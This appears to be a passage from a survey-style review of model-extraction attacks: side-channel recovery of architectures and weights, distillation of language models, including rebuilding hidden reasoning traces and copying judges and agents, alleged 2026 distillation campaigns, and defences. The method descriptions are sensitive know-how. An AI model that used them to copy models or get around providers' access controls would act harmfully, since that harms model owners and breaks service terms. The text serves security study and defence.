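*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) describes attacks on models running on ordinary processors. The attacker uses the same cloud provider as the target and manages to run a program on the same chip. Programs on a chip share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. By timing its own memory accesses, the attacker's program can tell which parts of the cache the target has used.

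Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and software libraries do this in blocks sized to fit the cache. The block size is public or easy to work out, so the attacker can count blocks to estimate the size of each matrix. If a library handles 256 rows at a time and the attacker counts four blocks, for example, the matrix has between 769 and 1,024 rows. Yan and colleagues show how matrix sizes translate into an architecture:

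- A fully connected network performs one matrix multiplication per layer, and the number of rows in a layer's weight matrix is the number of neurons feeding into it.
- A convolution layer performs one matrix multiplication per image in the batch, so a run of multiplications of the same size reveals how many images the model processes at once.
- The number of rows in the filter matrix is the number of filters.
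- Dividing the rows of the input matrix by the number of filters in the previous layer gives the area of a filter. With 576 rows and 64 filters, the area is 9, so the filter is 3 × 3.

When the target used the OpenBLAS library, the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 5.4 trillion to 16 for VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The attacker then trains each remaining candidate on the target's answers and keeps the best. If each candidate took a day to train, searching all the original VGG-16 candidates would take about 15 billion years, while searching the remaining ones would take 16 days.

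The attack doesn't recover any weights. The attacker must also know which library the target uses and run code on the same chip. Yan and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic, because the common libraries are mostly public and some cloud services let customers upload their own code. They justified attacking CPUs by citing how Facebook and Amazon ran models in 2018, but this reasoning applies less to today's large models, which mostly run on GPUs.

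### Memory accesses

Specialised chips for neural networks, called accelerators, usually keep weights and intermediate results in a separate memory chip. An attacker who can observe the connection between the two chips sees which addresses the accelerator reads and writes. Encrypting the data doesn't hide the addresses. When the accelerator starts reading from addresses it has just written, it has probably moved on to the next layer, and the number of those addresses shows how much data passed between the layers.

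Researchers who applied this method to AlexNet, an early image classifier, narrowed its structure to 24 possibilities. After training, the candidates' accuracies ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, so choosing the wrong one could lower accuracy by about 12 points. For SqueezeNet, a smaller network built from repeated modules, the trace left 329 possible structures, or nine if all the modules were identical. Three passes through the training data were enough to separate the good candidates from the poor ones, while full training took about 70.

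Memory traffic can also partly reveal the weights. ReLU turns many values into zero, and some accelerators save time by not writing zeros to memory. An attacker who controls the input can then see where a neuron switches on, which gives the ratio of its bias to its weights. The cryptanalytic attacks have to find this point from bends in the model's output, but here the attacker can see it for a single neuron in isolation.

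### Execution time and shared graphics processors

Timing is the only side channel an attacker can use over the internet. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents NightVision, an attack on language models whose services have removed the options that Carlini and colleagues used to find the last layer. NightVision finds the model's width from answers that reveal one logit at a time, then uses timing to estimate the number of layers and parameters. On models with at least 3 billion parameters, the parameter estimates were off by about 53% on average. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an error of that size would mean an estimate of about 33 billion or 107 billion. The paper concludes that to prevent such estimates, providers would have to defend against timing as well as restrict logits.

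On a shared machine, the order in which a program calls its operations can show, for example, that a convolution came before a pooling step, but not how many filters the convolution had. Attackers infer details like the number of filters by also measuring how long each operation took.

Graphics processors leak information in a similar way when several programs take turns on one. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks in which one program observes these switches and infers what another is running from the sequence of kernels (small programs) that a network launches. The attacks work only if the attacker shares the processor with the target.

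### Architecture from power and electromagnetic traces

With physical access, an attacker can record the power a chip draws or the electromagnetic field it gives off. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that in these recordings convolutions produce a repeating pattern with characteristic peaks, ReLU produces sharp spikes, and softmax produces a smooth curve. On a simple processor that does one thing at a time, the attacker can count the layers by eye. On graphics processors and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure), many operations run at once, so their patterns overlap.

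Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) reverse-engineered networks from timing and electromagnetic emissions in *CSI NN*. Their attacker is passive, only feeding the device known random inputs without tampering with it. According to their later summary, *SCA Strikes Back*, this was enough to find the layers, neurons, activation functions and weights of networks on a small device, without any training data. Activation functions are easy to recognise because their running times vary differently with the input. Sigmoid and tanh have similar running times, but other researchers have told them apart by their power use.

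Traces from a graphics processor need more interpretation. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded a processor's magnetic field, classified each step of the computation and estimated each layer's dimensions. The estimates were noisy and sometimes contradicted each other, so they searched for the possible network whose whole-number dimensions were closest to the estimates. Suppose one layer seems to have 510 outputs and the next 498 inputs. These numbers must be equal, and 504 minimises the sum of the squared changes.

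Horváth and colleagues conclude that attackers can recover full architectures as long as the target satisfies the attack's assumptions. These are usually that the model uses one of four activation functions, square filters and a stride (the distance a filter moves at each step) of 1 or 2. Most deployed models probably satisfy them, since few companies invent a new design. Some attacks only rank a list of well-known models by how well each fits the trace. Like metamodels, the attacks can't recognise a design outside the set they consider.

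### How a trace reveals a weight

Attackers recover weights with correlation analysis, a method that codebreakers developed for extracting keys from smart cards. A chip's power use depends partly on how many ones are in the binary number it is handling. The attacker knows the input, guesses the weight, calculates how many ones the result should contain, and checks the guess against the measured power use.

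Suppose a secret weight is 3, 5 or 6. The table gives the product in binary and the number of ones.

| Known input | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 5 | If the weight is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (two) | 101 (two) | 110 (two) |
| 3 | 1001 (two) | 1111 (four) | 10010 (two) |
| 5 | 1111 (four) | 11001 (three) | 11110 (four) |

If the power use is low for the first two inputs and high for the third, the weight isn't 5. But the attacker can't tell 3 from 6 this way, because doubling a number shifts its binary digits without changing how many are 1s. The chip then adds each product to a running sum, which may separate the two. If the sum was 1 and the input is 1, the result is 4 (100, one 1) for a weight of 3 and 7 (111, three 1s) for a weight of 6. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker repeats this with many inputs and picks the weight whose predicted counts of 1s correlate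 best with the measured power. The attacker then does the same for the next weight, using the recovered ones to calculate the running sum.

For the first weight in each filter, the attacker has no earlier sum to use. Networks usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which record the power of two in a separate part called the exponent. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* compared the correct value of the first weight with the best wrong guess that differed only in its exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the number of 1 bits differed by 0 or 1, so a little noise is enough to hide the difference.

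### What researchers have recovered

Horváth and colleagues' review covers 27 attacks that use physical traces. Twelve recover only the architecture, eleven recover weights, and the other four recover users' inputs. Every attack that recovers weights either assumes that the attacker knows the architecture or extracts it first. The table shows what the attacks on weights achieved.

| Format of the weights | Hardware | Bits recovered per weight |
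|---|---|---|
| Binary (1 bit) | FPGAs | 1, with up to 100% accuracy |
| 8-bit integer | FPGAs | 8 |
| 32-bit floating point | Mostly ordinary processors | 7 or 8 |

The number of bits an attack recovers from each weight is a poor guide to how much of the network it can extract. Outside binary networks, most of these attacks recovered only weights in the first layer, and most demonstrations covered only a single 3 × 3 filter, which has nine weights. Several research teams argued that their method would extend to whole networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports that nobody has yet extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from a device of this kind.

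BarraCUDA (2025), by Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, recovered convolution weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor for use in robots and cameras. But the target network was untrained, with random weights. To recover each weight, the attack also used the true values of the earlier weights instead of its own estimates, so errors couldn't accumulate.

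### From the first layer to the whole network

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, co-written by three of BarraCUDA's five authors, tested how much these shortcuts matter by simulating the attack on trained image classifiers with 16-bit weights. In the first tests, the simulated attacker knew the architecture and measured the number of changed bits without noise. The table shows how many traces, each a recording of one run of the model on one input, the attacker needed for a copy as accurate as the target.

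| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The same attack on AES, a standard cipher, needs fewer than ten traces. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter much more than size. Within VGG-11, the second layer took about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

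Deep layers are harder to attack because the attacker can only separate two candidate weights if the values multiplied by them vary from one input to the next. A cipher scrambles its data more at every step, but a classifier gradually discards the differences between inputs of the same class, so many values in deep layers are always zero or nearly constant. Real photographs of the kind the model was built for produce more variety there than random noise, which most earlier attacks used. This attacker therefore benefits from problem-domain data, as does one who trains a substitute. Choosing the position in the image where a filter's input varies most also helps. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 succeeded only with this refinement.

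Rounding causes more errors. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the sum stays at 8, and a weight that gave a product of 0.002 would leave the same trace. Late in a long sum, the true weight and its closest neighbours leave the same trace nearly every time. Low precision also defeats the cryptanalytic attacks, so attackers who measure the hardware instead still face the problem in a different form.

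Recovering a network's exact weights is much harder than making a working copy. For the small network, 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to match its accuracy of 84.45%, but some weights were still wrong after 150,000. Many of the wrong weights make no difference. For example, a weight whose input is always zero can't be recovered, but it never affects the output. However, the attack sometimes reversed all the signs for one class in the last layer, which made the copy consistently misclassify that class. A few labelled examples per class are enough to find and correct this error.

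Researchers disagree about how badly small errors accumulate. Horváth and colleagues added random noise to every weight of several networks and found that MobileNet, a compact image classifier, needed a correlation of 0.9994 between the copied and true weights to stay above 77.8% accuracy. Because they put the best accuracy of existing attacks at 99.75%, they considered a working copy of MobileNet out of reach. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* found that many errors disappear. After a change to the last digit of one weight, more than 80% of the running sums were correct again within a few steps, because rounding removed the difference. ReLU also removes errors by setting incorrect negative values to zero. The second result seems the better guide because it comes from running the extraction instead of assuming what its errors look like, though it applies to noise-free traces, which no real attacker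 has.

The simulated attack soon failed when noise was added. The signal is the number of ones in a 16-bit number, so it ranges from 0 to 16. Extracting the small network took about 200,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 4, and about 400,000 when it was 8. At 16, 800,000 traces weren't enough. The paper calls this growth exponential, but the number of traces only doubled from 4 to 8. To estimate the noise in a real measurement, the researchers reproduced BarraCUDA's conditions in simulation and raised the noise until the results matched. This gave a standard deviation of 850, more than 50 times the full range of the signal.

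With this noise and 12.24 million traces, the simulation recovered 85.76% of the first layer's weights and 76.39% of the second's under BarraCUDA's conditions. With a trained network, real images and no help from the true values, it recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. Better instruments would reduce the noise, but the researchers doubt this will be enough and think full extraction needs a new method.

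Models with 8-bit integer weights may be easier to copy, because the attacker has fewer candidates for each weight and integers don't have the rounding problem in the same form. Several of the attacks on FPGAs recovered 8-bit integers, but the simulation didn't test 8-bit integers.

### Memory faults

Some attackers interfere with the hardware instead of only observing it. Memory chips pack their cells so tightly that heavy use of one row can flip bits in the next. In some chips, whether a bit flips depends on the bits stored around it, so a program can infer parts of another program's data by watching which of its own bits change. The leak is partial but may still be useful. Knowing the first three bits of an 8-bit weight narrows it from 256 possible values to 32. The attacker could then train a substitute model while keeping each weight inside its range.

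Zhao and colleagues report that fault attacks are particularly effective against models that their owners adapted from a public network. This makes sense, because the attacker can download the public part and needs to recover only the owner's changes. Zhao and colleagues classify fault attacks as hardware side channels, while Horváth and colleagues exclude them because they define side-channel attacks as passive. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), who review attacks on neural-network hardware, treat fault injection and side channels as separate routes.

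### How a partial leak becomes a copy

The simplest way to get a working model from a recovered architecture is to build a substitute with that architecture and train it on the target's answers. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes such an attack on a binary network running on an FPGA. The attacker read the architecture from electromagnetic traces and then used an ordinary extraction attack.

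Knowing the architecture helps an attacker train a substitute but isn't essential, since a substitute with a different architecture often does nearly as well. It matters more to attackers who want the parameters, because correlation analysis and most cryptanalytic attacks can't start without it. If the trace shows that the target is a well-known public model, the owner may have used the public weights unchanged, in which case the attacker can download them instead of training anything.

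If the attacker has also recovered the weights of the first few layers, the substitute can keep them and learn only the rest. The attacker can tell where the recovery stopped working, because the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* tested such substitutes on its three classifiers. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer labelled images the substitute needed to get within 1.1 points of the target's accuracy, and the more often adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the target. Having the early layers helped attackers in split federated learning in the same way. A partial extraction is therefore a threat when the attacker has some suitable data, even though nobody has extracted a whole network of this kind.

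Traces can also help a cryptanalytic attack. Coqueret and colleagues (2026) combined an attack that needs only labels with electromagnetic measurements that showed whether individual ReLU neurons were on or off. The trace identifies which neuron caused a bend, which is hard to tell from the target's answers.

### Countermeasures and their cost

All the physical attacks that Horváth and colleagues reviewed assume that the device has no countermeasures and that the attacker has an identical device to practise on. Many defences against these attacks come from cryptography, where engineers have worked on the same leaks since the 1990s.

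- *Constant time.* The owner makes every operation take equally long, whatever its input. Maji and colleagues did this for ReLU on microcontrollers, according to *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*. Each operation then takes as long as its slowest case.
- *Masking.* The chip splits each secret into random parts and computes with the parts. For a weight of 5, it might pick 37 at random, compute 37*x* and −32*x*, and add the results at the end. It picks a new number each time, so the power use no longer follows the weight. This takes two multiplications instead of one, plus a supply of random numbers. ReLU is harder to mask, because max(0, 37) + max(0, −32) is 37 and not 5.
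- *Shuffling and random delays.* The chip changes the order or timing of its multiplications, so the attacker doesn't know which part of a trace belongs to which weight. This makes the attack need more traces but doesn't remove the leak.
- *Shielding and special circuits.* A shield can block electromagnetic emissions, and some circuit designs use nearly the same power for every value. Both require changes to the hardware.

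Horváth and colleagues say the countermeasures for neural networks are effective but reduce speed and take up more chip area, though they give no figures. Most of the published masking schemes protect binary networks, which can be masked with the least overhead. An owner with a larger network might protect only some layers, and the evidence on partial extraction suggests starting with the first ones, because an attacker has to recover them to reach the rest.

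The simplest defence against software side channels is not to share the machine. The attacks through caches and graphics processors all need a program on the same chip, so a model's owner can prevent them by renting a whole server, at a higher price. Dividing the cache between customers also works, but leaves each with less cache.

### Attacks on large language models

Most recent side-channel attacks on language models target the user's text, not the model. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) came closest to real deployments, observing encrypted traffic between users and 28 language models from major providers. Because the services send answers piece by piece, the size and timing of the packets depend on the text. For many of the models, the attack could identify conversations on a topic such as money laundering with no false alarms, even when other conversations outnumbered them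 10,000 to one, though it found only 5% to 20% of them. Padding packets, grouping tokens and sending dummy packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

Other attacks need access to the machine. *MoEcho* (2025) targets models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Which experts are busy depends on the text, so a program on the same machine can infer parts of the user's prompt or the answer. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a model's output from a trace of the cache, recorded while the processor turns token numbers back into words. This step is the same for every model, so an attacker can't learn the weights from the trace. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers prompts and answers from the electromagnetic emissions of the last layer, which is the layer Carlini and colleagues recovered from logits.

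Side-channel evidence about the language models themselves is more limited. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Nazari and colleagues recovered architectural details of language models running on small devices. NightVision's rough estimate of model size is the closest these attacks come to a real deployment of a model behind an interface.

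Recovering the weights of a large language model from traces looks far off. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with several matrix multiplications, while 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing weren't enough to extract a 21-layer network in the noise-free simulation. An attacker would also need physical access to the hardware, and companies usually run their largest models in their own or a cloud provider's data centres, spread over many processors. Phones, cars and cameras that run smaller models are much easier to get hold of, and their owners can take as many traces as they have time for.

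## Extraction of text models

Attackers usually can't access the hardware that runs a large language model, so they have to copy the model by learning from the text it returns. Zhao and colleagues put attacks on language models in their fifth class, along with attacks that recover prompts or training data. Most attempts to copy a language model use the same query-and-train loop as attacks on image classifiers. Papers on language models usually call the target the teacher and the substitute the student. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial models by solving equations, but other attackers have tried to copy the models' behaviour.

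### Why text is hard to copy

Because a text consists of tokens, an attacker can't estimate gradients or locate bends by making tiny changes to the input. The attacker can't try every input either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of ten tokens.

A text model's answers can be any length. The attacker trains the substitute to predict each token of the target's answer from the question and the tokens before it, and adds up the cross-entropy losses of the tokens. If the substitute gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.22. Each token works like a hard label, so a 500-token answer yields 500 labels, though all for the same question and answer.

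Most services also choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose the target assigns probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to three possible next words. Two independent draws agree with probability 0.66² + 0.24² + 0.10² = 0.50. Even a functionally equivalent copy would choose the same word as the target only half the time, and it would match the target on 20 such words in a row about once in a million tries.

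Fidelity in the usual sense is therefore of little use for free text, so researchers use other measures. Token-overlap F1 combines the share of the copy's words that appear in the target's answer with the share of the target's words that appear in the copy's. If the target writes "the capital of France is Paris" and the copy writes "the capital of France is Lyon", five of six words match in both directions, so the wrong answer scores 83%. Other researchers count matching answers to multiple-choice questions or have a language model judge the similarity. Many instead measure the copy's accuracy on a standard test.

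### Public models, cheap text and the limits of imitation

Attackers who target text models can start from an open language model that already captures grammar and many facts, so they need to query the target only for what the open model lacks. They also have plenty of inputs, since public collections contain more than 100,000 questions on mathematics, science and programming.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, copied models built on BERT, a public language model from Google that many companies adapted to tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. The attacker needed no real training data. A few hundred dollars' worth of queries, made from random sequences of words and a few rules for each task, produced substitutes only slightly worse than the targets. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026),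 which compares extraction attacks, lists the largest target at about 340 million parameters and classes the attack as not needing the target's probabilities.

Random words work as queries for extracting text models, which is surprising because random noise fails for image classifiers. The likely reason is that the substitute starts from a pre-trained model, and even a meaningless sentence consists of words that the model has learned to represent. An image of random pixels contains no edges or shapes for a network to recognise.

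Copying a chatbot differs from copying a single-task model because the owner sells a general ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the resulting models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. In more targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style, which raters notice immediately, but not its factual accuracy.

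A model's style appears in every answer, so an attacker can copy it from a few thousand examples, but a fact appears only in answers to questions that call for it. Krishna and colleagues' attack succeeded because each target model performed one narrow task, which the queries covered. To extract a general model, the attacker has to decide which abilities to copy and collect enough answers that demonstrate each one.

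### Learning from preferences

Developers usually finish training a chatbot by having it produce several answers and raising the probability of those preferred by people or by a model trained on people's choices. An attacker who minimises cross-entropy on the target's answers instead pushes the substitute towards the exact wording of each answer. In LoRD, which Liang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, the attacker copies the target using a method similar to preference training.

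According to Sun and colleagues, LoRD uses the target's answer to choose which of several nearby answers the substitute should prefer, and trains the substitute to widen the probability gap between that answer and the others. If the target's answer to a patient is "take it with food", for example, training should make "take it with a meal" more likely than "take it on an empty stomach", even though neither matches the target's answer word for word.

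Sun and colleagues report that this makes better use of each query and helps the attack withstand watermarks, which are statistical patterns that an owner hides in the text to identify copies trained on it. A substitute that learns from its own phrasing should be less likely to reproduce the pattern. Liang and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The method presumably helps less with questions the substitute can't answer well, since it then has no good answer to prefer.

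### Rebuilding hidden reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Training a substitute on traces transfers much more ability than training it on final answers alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists attacks on traces among the most urgent kinds of unauthorised distillation. To guard against these attacks, providers usually show customers only the answer and a short summary of the reasoning.

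Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether hiding the traces protects the model. Their method, Trace Inversion, replaces the missing traces with synthetic ones:

1. Collect full traces from an open reasoning model on 10,000 public questions, and have another model summarise them in the style of the target's summaries.
2. Train an inversion model to write the full trace when given the question, the summary and the answer.
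3. Send 10,000 other questions to the target, and run the inversion model on its answers and summaries.
4. Train the substitute on the synthetic traces and the target's answers.

The target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and the 10,000 queries cost $173.28. The synthetic traces may not match the target's real reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if the substitute learns well from them.

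The table gives the percentage accuracy of two substitutes, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The target scored 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench. The "weak model" is an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and R1 is a much stronger open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

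| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Synthetic traces, inversion model trained on the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
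| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Synthetic traces, inversion model trained on R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |

The paper's headline comparisons make the attack look more effective than it was. On JEEBench, the paper compares Qwen's 31.6% after the attack with the 19.7% it reached after training on the weak model's own traces. But Qwen scored 28.3% with no training, so the attack closed 3.3 points of a 57-point gap to the target. On MATH500, the paper compares Llama's 52.4% after the attack with 16.4% after training on answers and summaries, but that training had lowered Llama's score from 42.1%.

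An attacker who already has R1 also gains little from querying GPT-5.4 mini. R1's own traces matched or beat the synthetic ones in three of the four columns. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 is about as strong as this target, and expect the attack to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can see.

They also attacked R1, whose real traces are public and can serve as a comparison. Synthetic traces made with the weak model's help raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the gain from R1's real traces, which raised it to 43.7%. For Llama, the synthetic traces worked as well as the real ones (24.2% against 23.8%). This is better evidence that hidden reasoning can be replaced, but DeepSeek made the weak model by distilling R1, so the weak model's traces probably resembled R1's from the start. That wouldn't be true of another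 company's model.

When the target was R1 and the inversion model had also learned from R1, the synthetic traces sometimes gave better results than the real ones. For example, even without summaries, Qwen scored 74.1% on MATH500 with synthetic traces and 72.2% with real ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dead ends and backtracking in real traces, whereas the inversion model already has the answer and writes a direct path to it.

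When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of queries to GPT-5.4 mini from 5,000 to 15,000 (about $260 at the same price per query), Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0%, which was lower than before training, to 80.8%. The attack didn't improve code generation on LiveCodeBench, where Llama's score fell from 13.1% to about 10% and Qwen's stayed level at best.

### Judges, agents and specialist knowledge

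Some companies use a language model to grade the outputs of other models, which is cheaper than paying people and can supply rewards for further training. JudgeStealer, an attack by Sun and colleagues, copies this grading ability. A judge model may score one answer, compare two, or rank a whole list, and collecting each kind of judgment separately would take many more queries. The attacker requests only single scores and derives the comparisons and rankings from them. If five answers get 8, 6, 9, 3 and 5, the attacker has the ranking and all ten pairwise comparisons from five queries.

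The shortcut works because the judges are fairly consistent. Comparisons derived from scores matched the target's direct comparisons 88.70% of the time, so about one in nine of the derived labels is wrong. For scoring, the attacker picks answers that are varied, that the substitute is unsure about, or that might expose a bias in the judge. Against targets that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the substitutes' best accuracy across several settings was 73.3% on scores, 87.0% on pairs (guessing would get about half right) and 71.6% on rankings.

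In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Agents often rely on "skills", written packages of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. Stealing the skills is not enough to match a stronger agent's performance. When the researchers gave the same skills to a Codex agent running GPT-5.5 and a weaker agent running an open Qwen model, the Codex agent completed 80.44% of the tasks and the Qwen agent 30.64%. The stronger agent checks its results and recovers from errors without being told to.

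CapaTheft, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, turns a target agent's unwritten habits into instructions for a weaker agent. The attacker has the target do one example of each kind of task, compares the visible record of its steps with the weaker agent's failed attempts, and rewrites the weaker agent's skills to spell out what it missed. Over 20 kinds of task, with 29 new examples of each, the weaker agents passed 70.77% to 83.72% on average, depending on which agents were paired. In a separate comparison, the attack reached 71.27% with the target's records and 43.28% without them. The attacker never changes the weaker model's parameters, and the result is a set of better instructions for those 20 kinds of task. A service that shows customers each step for transparency reveals more than one that shows only the finished work.

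The third problem is what to ask when the attacker doesn't have a list of questions. *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) starts from a few questions in a field and has the target propose related subjects each time it answers. A question about diagnosing multiple sclerosis might lead to one about the disease during pregnancy. The attacker filters out duplicates, divides the budget evenly between the starting questions, and trains the substitute only at the end. Other methods choose questions based on the substitute's mistakes. MapSteal doesn't, because many of those mistakes didn't indicate a gap in knowledge. When 179 questions that the substitute had got wrong were reworded in a preliminary test, it answered 129 of them correctly.

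With 500 questions and answers from GPT-4.1, MapSteal gave the highest average accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of substitute and test in medicine and cybersecurity, beating the next best result by 0.2 to 2.1 points. On one set of medical exam questions, it raised the accuracy of the middle-sized substitute, which has four billion parameters, from 56.60% to 62.27%, but a rival method reached 61.00%. How the attacker explores seems to matter less than having 500 good answers in the right field.

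### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy abilities from its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for use as training rewards, harmless-sounding alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
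| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. OpenThoughts3, a public training set, has 1.2 million examples, less than a tenth of the number of exchanges in MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic also claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

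Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in naming the companies, citing network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

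Counting the exchanges also involves judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that a single request may look harmless and that the pattern over thousands reveals a campaign. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) refers to exchanges that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". She describes the offence as a breach of the companies' terms of service, a contractual violation.

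OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract protected reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign.

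This attribution is weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI isn't sure that all the operators were a single actor, and it didn't disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company offered no hard evidence for the connection. In September, Anthropic further accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

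In July, Moonshot had denied that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial came before both September reports and doesn't address them. When American officials raised the subject that month, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, and finds that training on American models' outputs has spread from universities into industry. This makes the accusations more plausible in general, but it doesn't show who was behind a particular account.

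The practice isn't confined to China. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and the use of closed services for it a grey area, and cites xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models as an example. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but none of the accusers has shown how much any accused model gained. Sixteen million exchanges could make a difference, since Zhang and colleagues changed a small model's scores with 10,000.

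### Defences and what the companies claim for them

An image classifier's owner can make the probabilities it returns less precise to hinder extraction. Most language-model services return only text, which is hard to change without making the answers worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the reasoning trace instead. It adjusts the probabilities from which the model draws each token so that the traces become much less useful for training another model, while the model remains useful to its customers. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can ignore such a trace and rebuild one from the answer.

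Tests may also have overstated how well these defences work. Researchers usually evaluate a substitute immediately after distillation, but a serious attacker would then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that had seemed effective failed after this further training. Simple attacks using data that current services readily provide improved reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. The researchers conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaks enough for an attacker to reconstruct approximate traces, and suggest that defences that examine batches of requests may work better.

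An owner can also try to waste the attacker's queries. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes Knowledge Trap, which flags customers whose questions resemble an extraction attack and adds remarks about obscure subjects, such as obsolete medical theories, to their answers. An attacker who bases each question on the last answer then asks about topics from a linked set of 1,500, which are factual but useless for the task. Across medicine, finance and law, this reduced the substitute's agreement with the target by only 6.2% on average, with no loss of accuracy for ordinary users. Attackers who don't base their questions on earlier answers are less affected. The detector also reacts to long questions, frequent use and words such as "define" and "explain", so a medical student who uses the model heavily might get these remarks too.

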